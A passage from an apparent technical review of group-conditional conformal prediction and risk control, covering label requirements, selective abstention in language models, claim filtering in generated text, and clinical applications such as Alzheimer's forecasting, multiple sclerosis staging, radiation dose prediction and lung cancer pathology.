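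A guarantee for every class at once requires more labels. Han and colleagues use a correction much like Zwart's, but allow each of the K classes a failure chance of only δ/(2K), where δ is the permitted chance that any class falls short. With a 90% target and 95% confidence, a finite threshold then requires at least 74 labels per class for 60 classes, or 64 per cluster for 20 clusters (1,280 in total). Prediction sets are very large near this minimum. With 79 labels per class, they were 4.4 times as large as those from ordinary recalibration on the same labels, and with 149 they were still 2.3 times as large.

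More precise thresholds require many more labels. The total needed to bring every threshold within ε of its ideal value grows in proportion to K log K/ε². Han and colleagues prove that no method with a fixed number of labels per class can improve on this rate in general. If the hospital labels cases as they arrive, rare classes increase the total further. In one simulation with 345 classes, each class needed at least 91 labels for a finite threshold, and the researchers drew 345 × 91 cases. When the most common classes were ten times as common as the rarest, 59% of the thresholds were still infinite.

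In *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026) use fresh labels more efficiently by learning new groups from them. They use some of the labels to train an audit model, which predicts how likely the old model's answer is to be correct for a given input. They then define a few overlapping groups by this predicted probability, such as cases where it is at most 50% or at most 70%. They use the remaining labels to calibrate the old model on these groups with the method by Gibbs and colleagues. Because the audit model is not trained on the remaining labels, each group has at least 1 − α coverage in the new population, whatever the kind of shift.

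The experiment used tissue images with and without tumours. The old model came from one hospital, and a tenth of the new population came from another. With 200 to 2,000 fresh labels, every method reached 90% coverage overall, but ordinary recalibration covered too few of the cases where the old model was unreliable. The audited versions covered more of those cases while keeping the sets about the same size. Retraining the classifier on the fresh labels instead gave overly large sets, whose size differed little between reliable and unreliable cases.

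The guarantee applies to groups that the audit model predicts to be unreliable, which may not be the cases where the old model fails. Zhou and colleagues show that the loss of coverage in the truly unreliable group is at most (1 + α)m/g, where m is the share of all cases that the audit model puts on the wrong side of the cutoff and g is the group's share of the population. If the group makes up 10% of the population and the audit model misplaces 2% of all cases, the bound guarantees only 68% coverage at a 90% target. Training a better audit model takes more labels, which leaves fewer for calibration.

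## Group guarantees for generated text and for systems that may abstain

A prediction set either contains the truth or misses it, but many AI outputs can be partly wrong. An outline of a tumour can leave out a tenth of it, and a generated paragraph can contain one false claim among twenty. Other systems may abstain from answering. Group guarantees exist for all of these cases, but they can mean much less than they appear to when a system may abstain.

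### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, replace "the set misses the truth" with a loss, a number for how bad an output is. The loss needs an upper limit B, and it must never rise as the output becomes more cautious. For a tumour outline, the loss could be the share of tumour pixels left out, and a more cautious outline includes pixels with lower probabilities. The method works as follows:

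1. Choose a limit α for the average loss, and let λ stand for how cautious the output is.
2. At each λ, add up the losses of the n calibration cases, plus one imaginary case with the worst possible loss, B.
3. Use the least cautious λ at which the average of these n + 1 losses is at most α.

With 99 calibration cases, B = 1 and α = 0.1, the 99 losses can add up to at most 9.

To see why this works, suppose the user also knew the new case's loss and chose the least cautious λ at which the n + 1 losses averaged at most α. By exchangeability, the new case is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected loss would be at most α. The actual rule uses the largest possible loss for the new case, so it is at least as cautious, and extra caution can't raise the loss. If the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, the method is identical to split conformal prediction.

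Angelopoulos and colleagues tested it on images of gut polyps, with 1,000 calibration images and a 10% limit on the average share of polyp pixels left out of the outlines. Over 1,000 random splits, the outlines left out 9.9% on average, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. A system that missed one polyp in ten completely and outlined the rest perfectly would also meet this limit.

If a more cautious λ can increase the loss, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to B. One fix is to replace the loss at each λ with the largest loss at that λ or any more cautious one. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) instead bases the guarantee on stability, meaning that adding the new case to the calibration data would barely change the loss.

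To control the loss within a group, the user applies the same rule to that group's calibration cases alone. The proof holds for any group fixed in advance, including a cluster found in the training data. The imaginary case has more effect in small groups. With 19 calibration cases and a 10% limit, the average loss on the real cases can be at most 5.3%. With fewer than nine calibration cases at the same limit, the group gets the most cautious output available, which corresponds to an infinite threshold.

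### The error rate among answered cases

Suppose a cluster contains 1,000 patients and its prediction sets have exactly 90% coverage. For 800 patients, the set lists several diagnoses and always includes the right one. The other 200 get a single diagnosis, which is wrong for 100 of them. If a clinic acts only on single diagnoses and refers everyone else to a doctor, half of the diagnoses it acts on are wrong.

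Conformal risk control doesn't prevent this. The natural loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a correct answer or an abstention. This loss never increases when the system abstains more, and its average in this cluster is 100/1,000, which meets a 10% limit. But the system answers only 20% of the cases, so its error rate among answered cases is 10%/20% = 50%. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) treats limiting the total loss over the predictions a user acts on and limiting the average loss per prediction acted on as separate goals.

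The second goal is harder because the system chooses which cases to answer, and answering fewer can raise the error rate. If a stricter threshold cuts the answers from 200 to 100 and the wrong ones from 20 to 15, the rate rises from 10% to 15%. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) instead scores each answered case as its loss minus α and each abstention as 0. If the population average of these scores is zero or less, the average loss among answered cases is at most α. In the clinic's cluster, the average is (100 × 0.9 − 100 × 0.1)/1,000 = 0.08, so the cluster fails. Other methods test the error rate among answered cases with Clopper–Pearson limits, as HC-ROCP did for severe cases.

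Any such limit forces some abstention. If a system's answers would be wrong in a share μ of all cases, it has to abstain on at least

(μ − α)/(1 − α)

of them, according to *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026). This is the rate for an ideal system that abstains only when it would be wrong. At a 10% limit, a cluster with 10% errors needs no abstentions, while a cluster with 55% errors needs them for at least half of its cases. The same error limit in every cluster can therefore mean very unequal service. The people turned away also have no guarantee. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) leaves them to human review or a more specialised model.

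### Abstention thresholds for groups of questions

Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, give each group of questions its own abstention threshold. Their method, HG-CRC, arranges the groups in a tree, with all questions at the top and narrower groups below. It works as follows:

1. Start with the narrowest groups. In each one, try 100 thresholds for the model's uncertainty, and keep the highest at which the Clopper–Pearson upper limit on the error rate among answered questions is at most 10%.
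2. Set the thresholds of wider groups in the same way, using only calibration questions that the narrower groups left unanswered.
3. For a new question, try the narrowest group first. If the model is too uncertain for that group's threshold, try the next group up, and abstain if no group accepts the question.

To cover all groups at once, HG-CRC divides the permitted 5% chance of failure by the number of groups. In the main experiment, the groups were easy, medium and hard questions, defined by the model's own uncertainty. Salem and colleagues used the 1,172 science questions of the ARC Challenge benchmark, with half for calibration and half for testing, and repeated the split 500 times. In the table, each of the last two columns gives the share of questions answered, the error rate among them, and the share of trials in which that rate exceeded 10%:

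| Model | Errors if it answers everything | Single threshold | HG-CRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 12.6% | 84.9% / 7.0% / 11.0% | 47.8% / 1.8% / 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6% | 69.5% / 6.7% / 9.0% | 47.5% / 2.0% / 0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 22.3% | 29.4% / 5.4% / 9.4% | 8.4% / 2.5% / 3.0% |

Separate thresholds helped more when the mix of questions changed. When hard questions rose from a third to half of the test set, a single threshold for Qwen exceeded the limit in 47% of trials, while separate thresholds for the three groups never did. With difficulty defined by another model's uncertainty, the figures were 31% and 2%.

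Most of the improvement came from answering fewer questions. With a single threshold at its usual, more permissive setting, the worst group exceeded the 10% limit in 70% to 96% of trials. Salem and colleagues also tuned the single threshold to answer the same share of questions as HG-CRC. Without a shift, the worst group then exceeded the limit in 1.0% of trials under both methods for Qwen, 2.4% under both for Gemma, and 2.0% under the single threshold and 2.2% under HG-CRC for Llama. This is unsurprising because the groups are bands of the uncertainty score that the thresholds apply to, so separate thresholds amount to little more than one stricter cutoff. HG-CRC does find that cutoff automatically.

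The 95% confidence is also not fully justified. A Clopper–Pearson limit holds for a threshold chosen beforehand, but HG-CRC picks the highest passing threshold from 100 candidates and corrects only for the number of groups.

On MMLU-Pro, a harder benchmark, Qwen and Gemma were wrong on more than 56% of questions. An ideal system could have met the 10% limit by abstaining on about half of them, but these models had to abstain on nearly every question because their uncertainty didn't separate right answers from wrong ones well enough. Changing the prompt can also break the guarantee. When Salem and colleagues asked Qwen to reason step by step but kept the old threshold, its error rate among answered questions rose from 7.3% to 20.3%.

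### Accepting fields from scanned receipts

*Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction* (Gurram, 2026) studied a system that reads receipts and either accepts each extracted value or sends it to a person. Claude Sonnet 5 extracted 13,859 fields from the text of 800 receipts, and 49% of those fields were correct. The goal was an error rate of at most 10% among accepted fields.

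Fields from one receipt tend to be right or wrong together, so they provide only about half as much evidence as the same number of independent fields. Reusing data caused a larger problem when Gurram fitted a flexible confidence score and its threshold to the same fields, in a subset of 6,901. This is much like drawing a cluster around low calibration scores. The error rate among accepted fields was 12.7%, and it exceeded 10% in 95% of the random splits.

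Gurram then compared progressively stronger guarantees over 40 splits. The grouped versions divided the fields into thirds by how clearly the system could locate each value on the receipt. On this measure, a "2" that appears in eight places scores an eighth as much as a value that appears once.

| Guarantee | Fields accepted | Errors among accepted | Splits above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| On average, flexible score, one threshold | 31.8% | 9.6% | 47.5% |
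| On average, simple score, three groups | 21.2% | 9.5% | 35% |
| 90% confidence in each group, fields treated as independent | 17.1% | 6.8% | 3% |
| The same, corrected for fields that fail together | 14.0% | 5.1% | 0% |
| 90% confidence in each group, receipts treated as independent | 6.0% | 2.0% | 0% |

Only the method in the last row relies on a realistic assumption about the data, and it limits the average error rate per receipt rather than the error rate over all accepted fields. It accepted no fields in 47.5% of splits. When Gurram also fitted the score on separate receipts, the share of accepted fields fell to 0.6%.

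Grouping helped when the score was poor. With the simple score and 90% confidence, it raised the share of accepted fields from 9.1% to 17.1%. The flexible score already used the information behind the groups, and adding the groups raised the error rate to 10.3% and slightly reduced the share of accepted fields. On a set of forms where 68% of fields were correct, grouping cut the certified share from 28.0% to 14.9%. On the same receipts with two weaker models, the methods with 90% confidence accepted at most 0.5% of fields, with or without groups.

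### Filtering the claims in a generated text

A language model's answer can mix true and false claims. In 2024, Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto proposed removing the doubtful ones:

1. Split each answer into separate claims and give each claim a confidence score.
2. For each calibration answer, check which claims are true, and record the confidence of the most confident false claim.
3. Set the threshold at the usual conformal quantile of these records, with one record per answer.
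4. In a new answer, keep only the claims whose confidence is above the threshold.

With a 90% target, at least 90% of filtered answers contain no false claim, on average. An empty answer counts as a success, so the problem of abstention arises here too. *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (2026) measured it in systems that look up documents before answering. At a 95% target, filtering left GPT-6 Luna with non-empty answers to only 17% of questions from the Natural Questions dataset. Of those answers, 89% were fully supported, up from 65% without filtering. Counting empty answers as successes gives a success rate of about 98%, which is above the target. Across all the models and datasets, 17% to 60% of answers were non-empty, and 89% to 96% of those were fully supported.

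The guarantee can also fail for particular topics. *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation* (Liu and Wu, 2024) studied biographies of 8,541 people written by two language models, with the people sorted into 77 overlapping groups by attributes such as sex. Liu and Wu calibrated on 80% of the people and tested on the rest. A single threshold reached its target coverage overall, but coverage within the groups missed it by up to 10 percentage points on average.

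They tried two remedies. One repeatedly finds the group with the largest size-weighted error and resets the threshold for its members. The other uses quantile regression to predict the threshold from the confidence scores and group memberships. Both reduced the average group error for both language models and all three confidence scores. Each test set had only about 1,700 people, so sampling noise inflates these errors, but it also inflates the errors under a single threshold and so doesn't explain the improvement.

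Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses*, calibrate each group separately and use a different score. Their method, MACI, sorts the claims by their estimated probability of being true, highest first, and keeps adding claims while the product of their probabilities stays above the group's threshold. If three claims have probabilities of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.90, the running products are 0.99, 0.94 and 0.85, so a threshold of 0.9 keeps the first two.

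In one test, Noh and colleagues used 1,500 medical answers for calibration and 500 for testing, with an 80% target and 30 repetitions. They treated answers as high-risk if they were long or contained many numbers or words such as "always". Each cell gives the share of answers without a false claim, followed by the average share of claims kept:

| Method | All answers | High-risk answers |
|---|---|---|
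| Single threshold | 80% / 6% | 73% / 6% |
| Threshold that varies with features | 81% / 56% | 78% / 43% |
| MACI | 80% / 71% | 80% / 64% |

MACI's probabilities come from three language models, which accounts for some of its advantage, but it still kept the most claims when all the methods used the same confidence scores. A language model also did the fact-checking in this dataset, so a claim counts as "false" if that model found no support for it in a reference answer. When Noh and colleagues made the test questions harder than the calibration questions, MACI's coverage fell to between 65% and 77% in the three risk groups. Resampling the calibration answers to resemble the new questions raised coverage to between 75% and 84%.

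The theorem behind MACI covers any grouping rule that is fixed in advance and uses only the prompt and the claims, so the groups could be clusters of prompts found in the training data. The 90% guarantee would then hold for each cluster, but empty answers would still count as successes.

### Clusters of generated samples

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Prediction for Generative Models via Adaptive Cluster-Based Density Estimation*, use clusters for a different purpose. Their method, CP4Gen, builds prediction sets for models that generate many possible outcomes for one input, such as simulations of the climate:

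1. For each input, generate a number of samples and divide them into K clusters with k-means.
2. Describe each cluster by a normal distribution with the same mean and spread, weighted by its share of the samples.
3. Score a candidate answer by how unlikely it is under the cluster that fits it best.
4. Calculate one threshold from the whole calibration set, and keep every candidate whose score is at or below it.

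The prediction set is a union of up to K ellipsoids, or intervals if the answer is a single number. If the samples for tomorrow's wind speed gather around 5 and 15 metres per second, the set might be the intervals 4 to 6 and 13 to 17. An earlier method puts a ball of the same size around every sample, so a few stray samples can make the set larger and break it into many pieces. In the experiments, CP4Gen produced smaller and simpler sets.

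The method clusters the possible answers to each question separately. It doesn't cluster people, prompts or days, and its 90% guarantee is only marginal.

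## What clinical studies have measured

Clinical researchers have mostly calibrated on groups they defined themselves, for example by diagnosis or genetic risk, and tested the results on existing data. Their findings are still relevant to learned clusters because they show how much coverage varies between groups of real patients and what happens when a group is small.

### Forecasts for Alzheimer's disease

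*When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* audits forecasts for people in two existing cohorts, 400 from ADNI and 658 from OASIS-3. The researchers tested two forecasting models on each cohort. One was a latent ODE, which treats decline as a continuous process, and the other was a joint flow, which learns the distribution of all the markers together. The models used each person's first visit to forecast markers of Alzheimer's disease 12, 24 and 48 months later. ADNI had 26 markers, covering the proteins amyloid and tau, loss of brain tissue, and cognition. OASIS-3 had seven.

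A visit counted as covered only if every marker was inside its band. To do this with one threshold, the researchers divided each marker's error by a typical error for that marker and used the largest result as the visit's score.

They chose nine attributes in advance, such as age and diagnosis, and fixed one subgroup to audit for each before looking at coverage. For eight of them this was the subgroup at highest risk. For sex, which has no obvious risk direction, they used men. The table gives results for eight subgroups in ADNI with the joint flow. Each cell shows coverage with a population-wide threshold, with a separate threshold for the group, and with the repaired method described below:

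| Group | Test visits | 90% target | 95% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of the APOE4 risk gene | 45 | 86.7 / 55.6 / 91.1% | 95.6 / 57.8 / 93.3% |
| Alzheimer's diagnosis | 55 | 89.1 / 70.9 / 90.9% | 94.5 / 76.4 / 94.5% |
| Dementia rating (CDR-SB) above 4 | 40 | 82.5 / 77.5 / 90.0% | 87.5 / 72.5 / 95.0% |
| Cognitive test score (MMSE) below 24 | 45 | 88.9 / 71.1 / 88.9% | 95.6 / 66.7 / 95.6% |
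| Aged 80 or over | 103 | 85.4 / 89.3 / 93.2% | 97.1 / 92.2 / 96.1% |
| At most 12 years of education | 56 | 91.1 / 83.9 / 92.9% | 94.6 / 82.1 / 96.4% |
| Non-White | 81 | 95.1 / 81.5 / 95.1% | 100 / 82.7 / 97.5% |
| Male | 277 | 90.6 / 92.4 / 91.0% | 97.8 / 93.5 / 96.0% |

Separate thresholds often made coverage much worse. For non-White participants, coverage at the 90% target fell from 95.1% to 81.5%.

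The audit covers 68 combinations of cohort, attribute, forecaster and target. Its abstract attributes 57 failures to population-wide bands, but the main text gives failure rates of 44% for those bands and 71% for separate thresholds. The 57 is probably the number of combinations in which at least one of the two methods failed.

Some of these failures are likely noise, because the audit counts any coverage more than one percentage point below the target as a failure. A group with 45 test visits and a true coverage of exactly 90% would fail nearly half the time. The largest shortfalls are too big to be noise. For people with two copies of APOE4, the 95% confidence interval around the 57.8% coverage runs from 51% to 78%, far below the 95% target.

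With a single threshold for the whole population, coverage averaged 6.1 points below the target in groups defined by genetic risk or disease severity. It averaged exactly the target across demographic groups, but only because better-covered groups offset shortfalls of about 5 points among people aged 80 or over and up to 9 points among people with little education.

### Too few patients, or larger errors

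The audit traces the failures to two causes. The first is that some groups are rare, which is a problem when each group has its own threshold. A group's highest finite threshold is the largest of its n calibration scores, so average coverage with a finite band cannot exceed n/(n + 1). This limit is 75% with three cases, 90% with nine and 95% with 19.

Standard Mondrian calibration avoids this problem by returning an infinite band when a group has too few cases. The researchers considered infinite bands useless to a clinician, so they used the largest score instead, which keeps the band finite. The low coverage in the table results from this substitution and doesn't contradict the Mondrian guarantee.

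The method sets a separate threshold for each group at each of the three forecast horizons, so some thresholds are based on very few cases. People with two copies of APOE4 made 45 visits, or about 15 per horizon, and each calibration set contained about 18% of the cohort. By a rough calculation, each threshold for this group came from about three cases. Across 1,346 group calibrations in ADNI with a 95% target, measured coverage differed from the theoretical value by only 0.2 percentage points on average.

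The second cause is that the population-wide threshold is too low for a group with larger errors, as in the earlier example of easy and hard cases. More data doesn't help, so the hard cases would stay at 57% coverage even with a million calibration cases. The researchers call this cause "tail-heaviness", but their proof doesn't require a heavy-tailed distribution in the usual statistical sense. In that example, the hard cases' errors are normally distributed with a larger spread.

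The larger a group is, the less its coverage can fall below the target, as with a class inside a cluster. With a 90% target, coverage can fall short by at most 10 points for a group that makes up half of the population, and by at most 40 points for one that makes up a fifth. Among the larger groups in the audit, coverage fell steadily as the group's own threshold rose relative to the shared one, with a correlation of −0.83.

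Of the two causes, rarity does more harm at the 95% coverage target, where a group needs 19 cases instead of the nine needed at 90%. The shared band is narrower at 90%, so larger errors do more harm there.

### The repair and its limits

The researchers combined three steps:

1. Give each group its own threshold, so that groups with larger errors get wider bands.
2. Divide the cohort into ten parts and train a forecaster for each part without using the people in it. To calibrate for one part, use the scores from the other nine. This raises the typical number of visits behind each threshold from about 17 to about 78.
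3. If a group's threshold is lower than the population-wide one, use the population-wide one.

After the second step, the scores come from ten different forecasters, which lowers the guaranteed overall coverage from 1 − α to slightly below 1 − 2α. For a 90% target, the guarantee is just under 80%, although measured coverage stayed close to the target.

Results for two groups show why the first two steps are both necessary. People with at least one copy of APOE4 are common but have larger prediction errors. At the 90% target, a shared threshold covered 88.9% of their visits. Adding more data to the shared threshold lowered coverage to 86.2%, while giving them their own threshold raised it to 91.6%. People with a dementia rating above 4 are rare. At the 95% target, their own threshold covered 72.5% of visits, and the additional calibration cases raised this to 95.0%. Their bands doubled from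 0.8 to 1.6 times the width of a shared band.

With the full repair, coverage was no more than one percentage point below the target for 91% of the groups across all 68 combinations, and the median width was 1.2 times that of a shared band. The method by Gibbs and colleagues gave almost the same coverage on the same groups. At the 95% target, its bands for the clinical groups were 1.68 times as wide as the shared band, compared with 1.42 times for the joint flow.

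The repair could only partly help the rarest groups. For people with two copies of APOE4 in ADNI, coverage reached 93.3% against a 95% target. By the same rough calculation as before, each horizon now had about 13 cases, which puts the ceiling on coverage at about 93%.

Combinations of risks were even harder to cover. For people in ADNI with APOE4 and a dementia rating above 4, a shared threshold covered only 64% at the 90% target. A threshold for all APOE4 carriers raised coverage to 73%, and the full repair raised it to 86%. At the 95% target, the repair had about 12 calibration cases, which set a ceiling of 92%, and it reached 91%. The percentages reported for this group are all multiples of 1/22, so they are probably based on only 22 test visits.

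The same pattern appeared in OASIS-3, but the researchers trained new forecasters on that dataset, so the result doesn't show whether thresholds from one cohort work in another.

Both causes would affect learned clusters. Clustering groups by their scores might reduce both, since rare groups with similarly large errors could share a threshold, but the audit did not test this.

### Brain volumes measured at irregular visits

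In *Uncertainty-Calibrated Prediction of Randomly-Timed Biomarker Trajectories with Conformal Bands*, Tassopoulou, Stamouli and colleagues (2025) predicted changes over time in the volume of the hippocampus, which shrinks in Alzheimer's disease, and of the ventricles, the brain's fluid-filled spaces. They used existing data on 2,200 people from ADNI and the Baltimore Longitudinal Study of Aging. The inputs included demographic and clinical details and the volumes of 145 brain regions at the first visit.

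Patients came back at different times, so the method calculates the error at each later visit, divides it by the model's estimated uncertainty, and uses the largest result as the patient's score. A 90% band then contains all of a patient's measurements with probability at least 90%. The researchers tested five predictors and found that some predictors' bands covered too many patients and others too few without conformal calibration, but all five reached the target once it was applied.

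They also calibrated separately by diagnosis, APOE4 status, sex, race and education, all groups they named in advance. The Mondrian argument gives each of these groups its own guarantee, but coverage can still be lower for some patients within a group. It is probably lower for patients with many visits, since each visit is another chance to fall outside the band. If each visit had an independent 97% chance of being inside, the band would contain every visit for 91% of patients with three visits and 83% of those with six.

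Tassopoulou and colleagues also used the bands to classify patients as high-risk. A standard risk score uses the predicted rate of change in brain volume. They replaced that rate with the worst rate consistent with the band, and identified 17.5% more of the patients with mild cognitive impairment who later developed Alzheimer's disease. A score based on the worst case tends to flag more people, so the value of this gain also depends on the number of false alarms.

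### Two stages of multiple sclerosis

Multiple sclerosis often begins with a relapsing-remitting stage, in which patients relapse and partly recover, and later enters a secondary progressive stage of steady decline. Doctors usually recognise the change about three years late. In *Conformal prediction enables disease course prediction and allows individualized diagnostic uncertainty*, Sreenivasan, Vaivade and colleagues (2025) trained a random forest on Swedish registry data to identify a patient's stage at each hospital visit.

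The researchers calibrated separately for each stage, so the groups were two named diagnoses. They used 5,771 visits by 720 patients for calibration and 28,323 visits by 3,595 other patients for testing. The data were retrospective, and the study had no test outside Sweden.

| Target | Coverage, relapsing-remitting | Coverage, secondary progressive | Visits given both labels, relapsing / progressive |
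|---|---|---|---|
| 93% | 92.2% | 94.2% | 0.5% / 0.7% |
| 95% | 94.5% | 96.1% | 4.1% / 7.9% |
| 99% | 98.5% | 99.0% | 12.6% / 33.2% |

The main analysis used the 93% target because it gave the most correct single-label predictions on the test set. At that target, 7.8% of relapsing-remitting visits and 5.8% of secondary progressive visits received a wrong single label, compared with the permitted 7%. The small excess for relapsing-remitting visits is not surprising, because predictions for the same patient's visits tend to be right or wrong together. If each patient counted as one observation, realised coverage for that stage would have a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point.

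Coverage varied far more between patients. In the test set, 118 patients (3.3%) accounted for 57% of the wrong progressive labels. These patients averaged about eight wrongly labeled visits each, roughly as many visits as the average patient had in total.

Sreenivasan and colleagues examined these patients and sorted them by hand. For 83% of the 118, the model predicted the progressive stage before the registry recorded it. Some of these "errors" may be late diagnoses, since coverage here means agreement with the registry. Most of the others were clearly model errors. They included patients whose disability was high because they had recovered poorly from relapses, not because the disease was progressing.

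Another 40 patients accounted for 55% of the wrong relapsing-remitting labels. Most were under 40 or had relatively low disability, which is unusual in the progressive stage. A clustering algorithm might group such patients by age and disability score, and the group could then have its own threshold. The study did not test this, and with only 253 progressive patients in the calibration set, such a cluster would probably be small.

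### Radiation doses in three parts of the body

The exact guarantee does not cover calibration that treats visits as independent patients. The problem is more extreme in medical images, because one patient's scan contains many thousands of voxels, the small cubes that make up a three-dimensional image. Brodeur, Charest and Archambault (2026) avoid it in *A First Application of Split Conformal Prediction for Dose Prediction* by giving each patient a single score.

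One study tested a model that predicts the radiation dose at every voxel for patients with head and neck cancer. It used an existing public dataset and repeatedly divided 100 held-out patients into 50 for calibration and 50 for testing. One of the two scores it tried was the patient's largest voxel error, which guarantees that the intervals contain the true dose at every voxel for at least 90% of patients. The resulting intervals were at least 44 grays wide, more than half of the possible range of 0 to 80 grays.

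The second score is the 90th percentile of the patient's voxel errors. The guarantee is then that, with probability at least 90%, the intervals are right for at least 90% of a patient's voxels. Since the remaining tenth could all be in one important organ, Brodeur and colleagues also calibrated separately on three regions: the tumour target, the organs at risk, and the rest of the body. Each cell gives the share of voxels covered, followed by the median interval width in grays:

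| Calibration | Organs at risk | Tumour target | Rest of the body |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 96.0% / 17.9 | 99.1% / 17.9 | 93.5% / 17.7 |
| Separate thresholds | 94.8% / 15.4 | 95.3% / 8.6 | 95.1% / 19.2 |
| One threshold, errors scaled by uncertainty | 96.0% / 15.5 | 95.5% / 8.6 | 93.5% / 12.2 |
| Separate thresholds, errors scaled by uncertainty | 94.5% / 14.6 | 94% / 8.1 | 94.4% / 12.6 |

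With separate thresholds, an average of 90% to 91% of patients in each region met the requirement over 25 random splits. With scaled errors, the average was 89% to 90%. The standard deviation across splits was 4 to 7 points, about what theory predicts for 50 calibration and 50 test patients.

A single threshold made the intervals in the tumour target wider than necessary, and separate thresholds halved their width. Scaling each error by the model's estimated uncertainty also halved it, without any groups, and narrowed the intervals in the rest of the body as well. As on the bike-rental data, improving the score worked at least as well as dividing the data.

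These regions are parts of the body, not clusters of patients. Every patient has all three, so all 50 calibration patients contribute to every threshold, whereas dividing them into three clusters would leave about 17 in each. But setting thresholds by region doesn't guarantee coverage for a type of patient whose dose is hard to predict everywhere. The organs at risk also share one threshold, so the intervals could still miss the dose throughout a small organ.

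Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that the intervals may be too wide for clinical use. They point out that doctors can often choose between several good plans. One plan might spare the left salivary gland and another the right, so the interval for each gland has to include both high and low doses. The prediction set then includes a plan that gives both glands a high dose, which no doctor would accept.

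### Clusters of tissue in lung cancer slides

In *Implementing Trust in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Diagnosis*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used learned clusters to remove uninformative tissue, not to set separate thresholds. Their system, TRUECAM, distinguishes two types of lung cancer, adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma, on microscope slides. One component makes the model's uncertainty grow with distance from its training data, another filters tissue, and the third is conformal prediction. The preprint and the version published in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* in June 2026 both describe these three components. The results below come from the preprint.

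A slide is too large to process whole, so the system divides it into small tiles. Many contain normal or dead tissue, yet training labels every tile with the patient's cancer type. TRUECAM filters them as follows:

1. Train a model on all the tiles and run k-means on its internal representation of them. A measure of how well the clusters separate favoured three.
2. Identify the ambiguous cluster. In the training data, one cluster came mostly from adenocarcinoma slides, one mostly from squamous cell slides, and the third from both. The third contained two thirds of all tiles.
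3. Discard the tiles in the ambiguous cluster and retrain the model on the rest.
4. On a new slide, ignore every tile that falls in the ambiguous cluster.

The training data fix this rule before calibration, so the marginal guarantee still holds. There is no guarantee for any cluster of patients.

Zhang and colleagues trained and tested the main model on 941 slides from TCGA, a US cancer archive, and then tested it externally on 1,306 slides from 416 patients in a separate collection, CPTAC. Both datasets were retrospective. Filtering out tiles raised patient-level accuracy by 2.8% on TCGA and 8.1% on CPTAC. Removing the same number of tiles at random lowered accuracy, so the improvement came from the choice of tiles.

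On TCGA, the original model misclassified 14 test patients. With a 95% coverage target, TRUECAM misclassified fewer than four, but part of this improvement came from abstaining on about 15 patients, for whom it returned both cancer types. An intermediate version without the tissue filter was wrong for about one patient in eight when it had to give every patient a single answer. With a 99% target, it was wrong for 1.9% of the patients who got a single answer. Coverage met the target on both collections.

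Before classifying a slide, TRUECAM also checks whether it resembles the training data, using the main model's uncertainty about the slide's tiles. Zhang and colleagues tested the check on 631 patients with bladder, eye, uterine or adrenal cancer. When half of the patients had one of these cancers and the check was off, coverage at a 95% target fell to 47.8%. This is because neither lung cancer label can be right for those patients, so 95% coverage of the other half gives 47.5% overall.

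The check identified 92.9% of the unfamiliar slides at a setting where 95% of the slides it flagged were unfamiliar. But catching 99% meant also rejecting 39% of the genuine lung cancer slides. TRUECAM therefore lets some unfamiliar slides through, although a bladder tumour that passes the check can't get a correct label. It uses conformal risk control to compensate with larger prediction sets, which kept overall coverage near 95% for many different mixes of patients but led to more abstentions.

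For sex and race, the study measured differences in accuracy and in the average size of the prediction sets, but not coverage. The table shows how much TRUECAM reduced the gap between the best and worst groups, compared with the original model. The accuracy figures are without conformal prediction, and the set sizes are at a 90% target:

| Gap | TCGA | CPTAC |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy by race | −38.1% | −78.3% |
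| Set size by race | −42.2% | −27.4% |
| Set size by sex | −51.6% | −73.0% |

Equal average set sizes don't guarantee equal coverage. Suppose the system abstains on 20% of patients in each of two groups by returning both labels, and gives everyone else a single label. The average set has 1.2 labels in both groups, but if the single label is wrong for 2% of all patients in one group and 15% in the other, coverage is 98% and 85%. The fairness results for TCGA come from only 189 patients, so the gaps between racial groups are likely to be noisy.

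### From existing data to clinical use

None of these studies fixed its thresholds and then followed new patients. Sreenivasan and colleagues list the lack of prospective data as a limitation and offer their online tool for research use only. Zhang and colleagues did not test how pathologists would work with TRUECAM when it abstains. The tests of learned groups on hospital records, skin images and medical spending, described earlier, also used existing data. This evidence can't show whether thresholds for learned clusters would keep their coverage in routine care.

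Prospective evidence is rare for medical AI in general. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, examined every AI device the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised by December 5, 2025. They linked only 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered trials, 30 of which were prospective. Only three trials measured outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death or serious illness. They found three trials in radiology, which accounts for 1,059 of the devices.

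These counts may be too low, because the researchers found the trials through links in FDA summaries and would have missed any that weren't linked. They also note that the FDA has unpublished monitoring data. But most devices reach the market by showing "substantial equivalence" to an existing product, which doesn't require a prospective trial.

Evidence about subgroups is even scarcer. Of the 34 trials, nine reported any subgroup analysis, and only three reported results by race or ethnicity. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found reports of study participants' demographic characteristics for only 31 of 691 devices cleared through 2023. Among the 323 devices with a reported sample size, the median was 300. Splitting 300 patients equally among 20 clusters would leave 15 in each, too few for a finite threshold at a 95% target.

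A prospective test of learned clusters would need many more patients than most of these trials enrolled. At the earlier estimate of roughly 300 labelled patients per cluster, certifying 20 clusters would take about 6,000 patients, and correcting for multiple tests would raise that number. Of the 34 registered trials, 25 enrolled 500 people or fewer.

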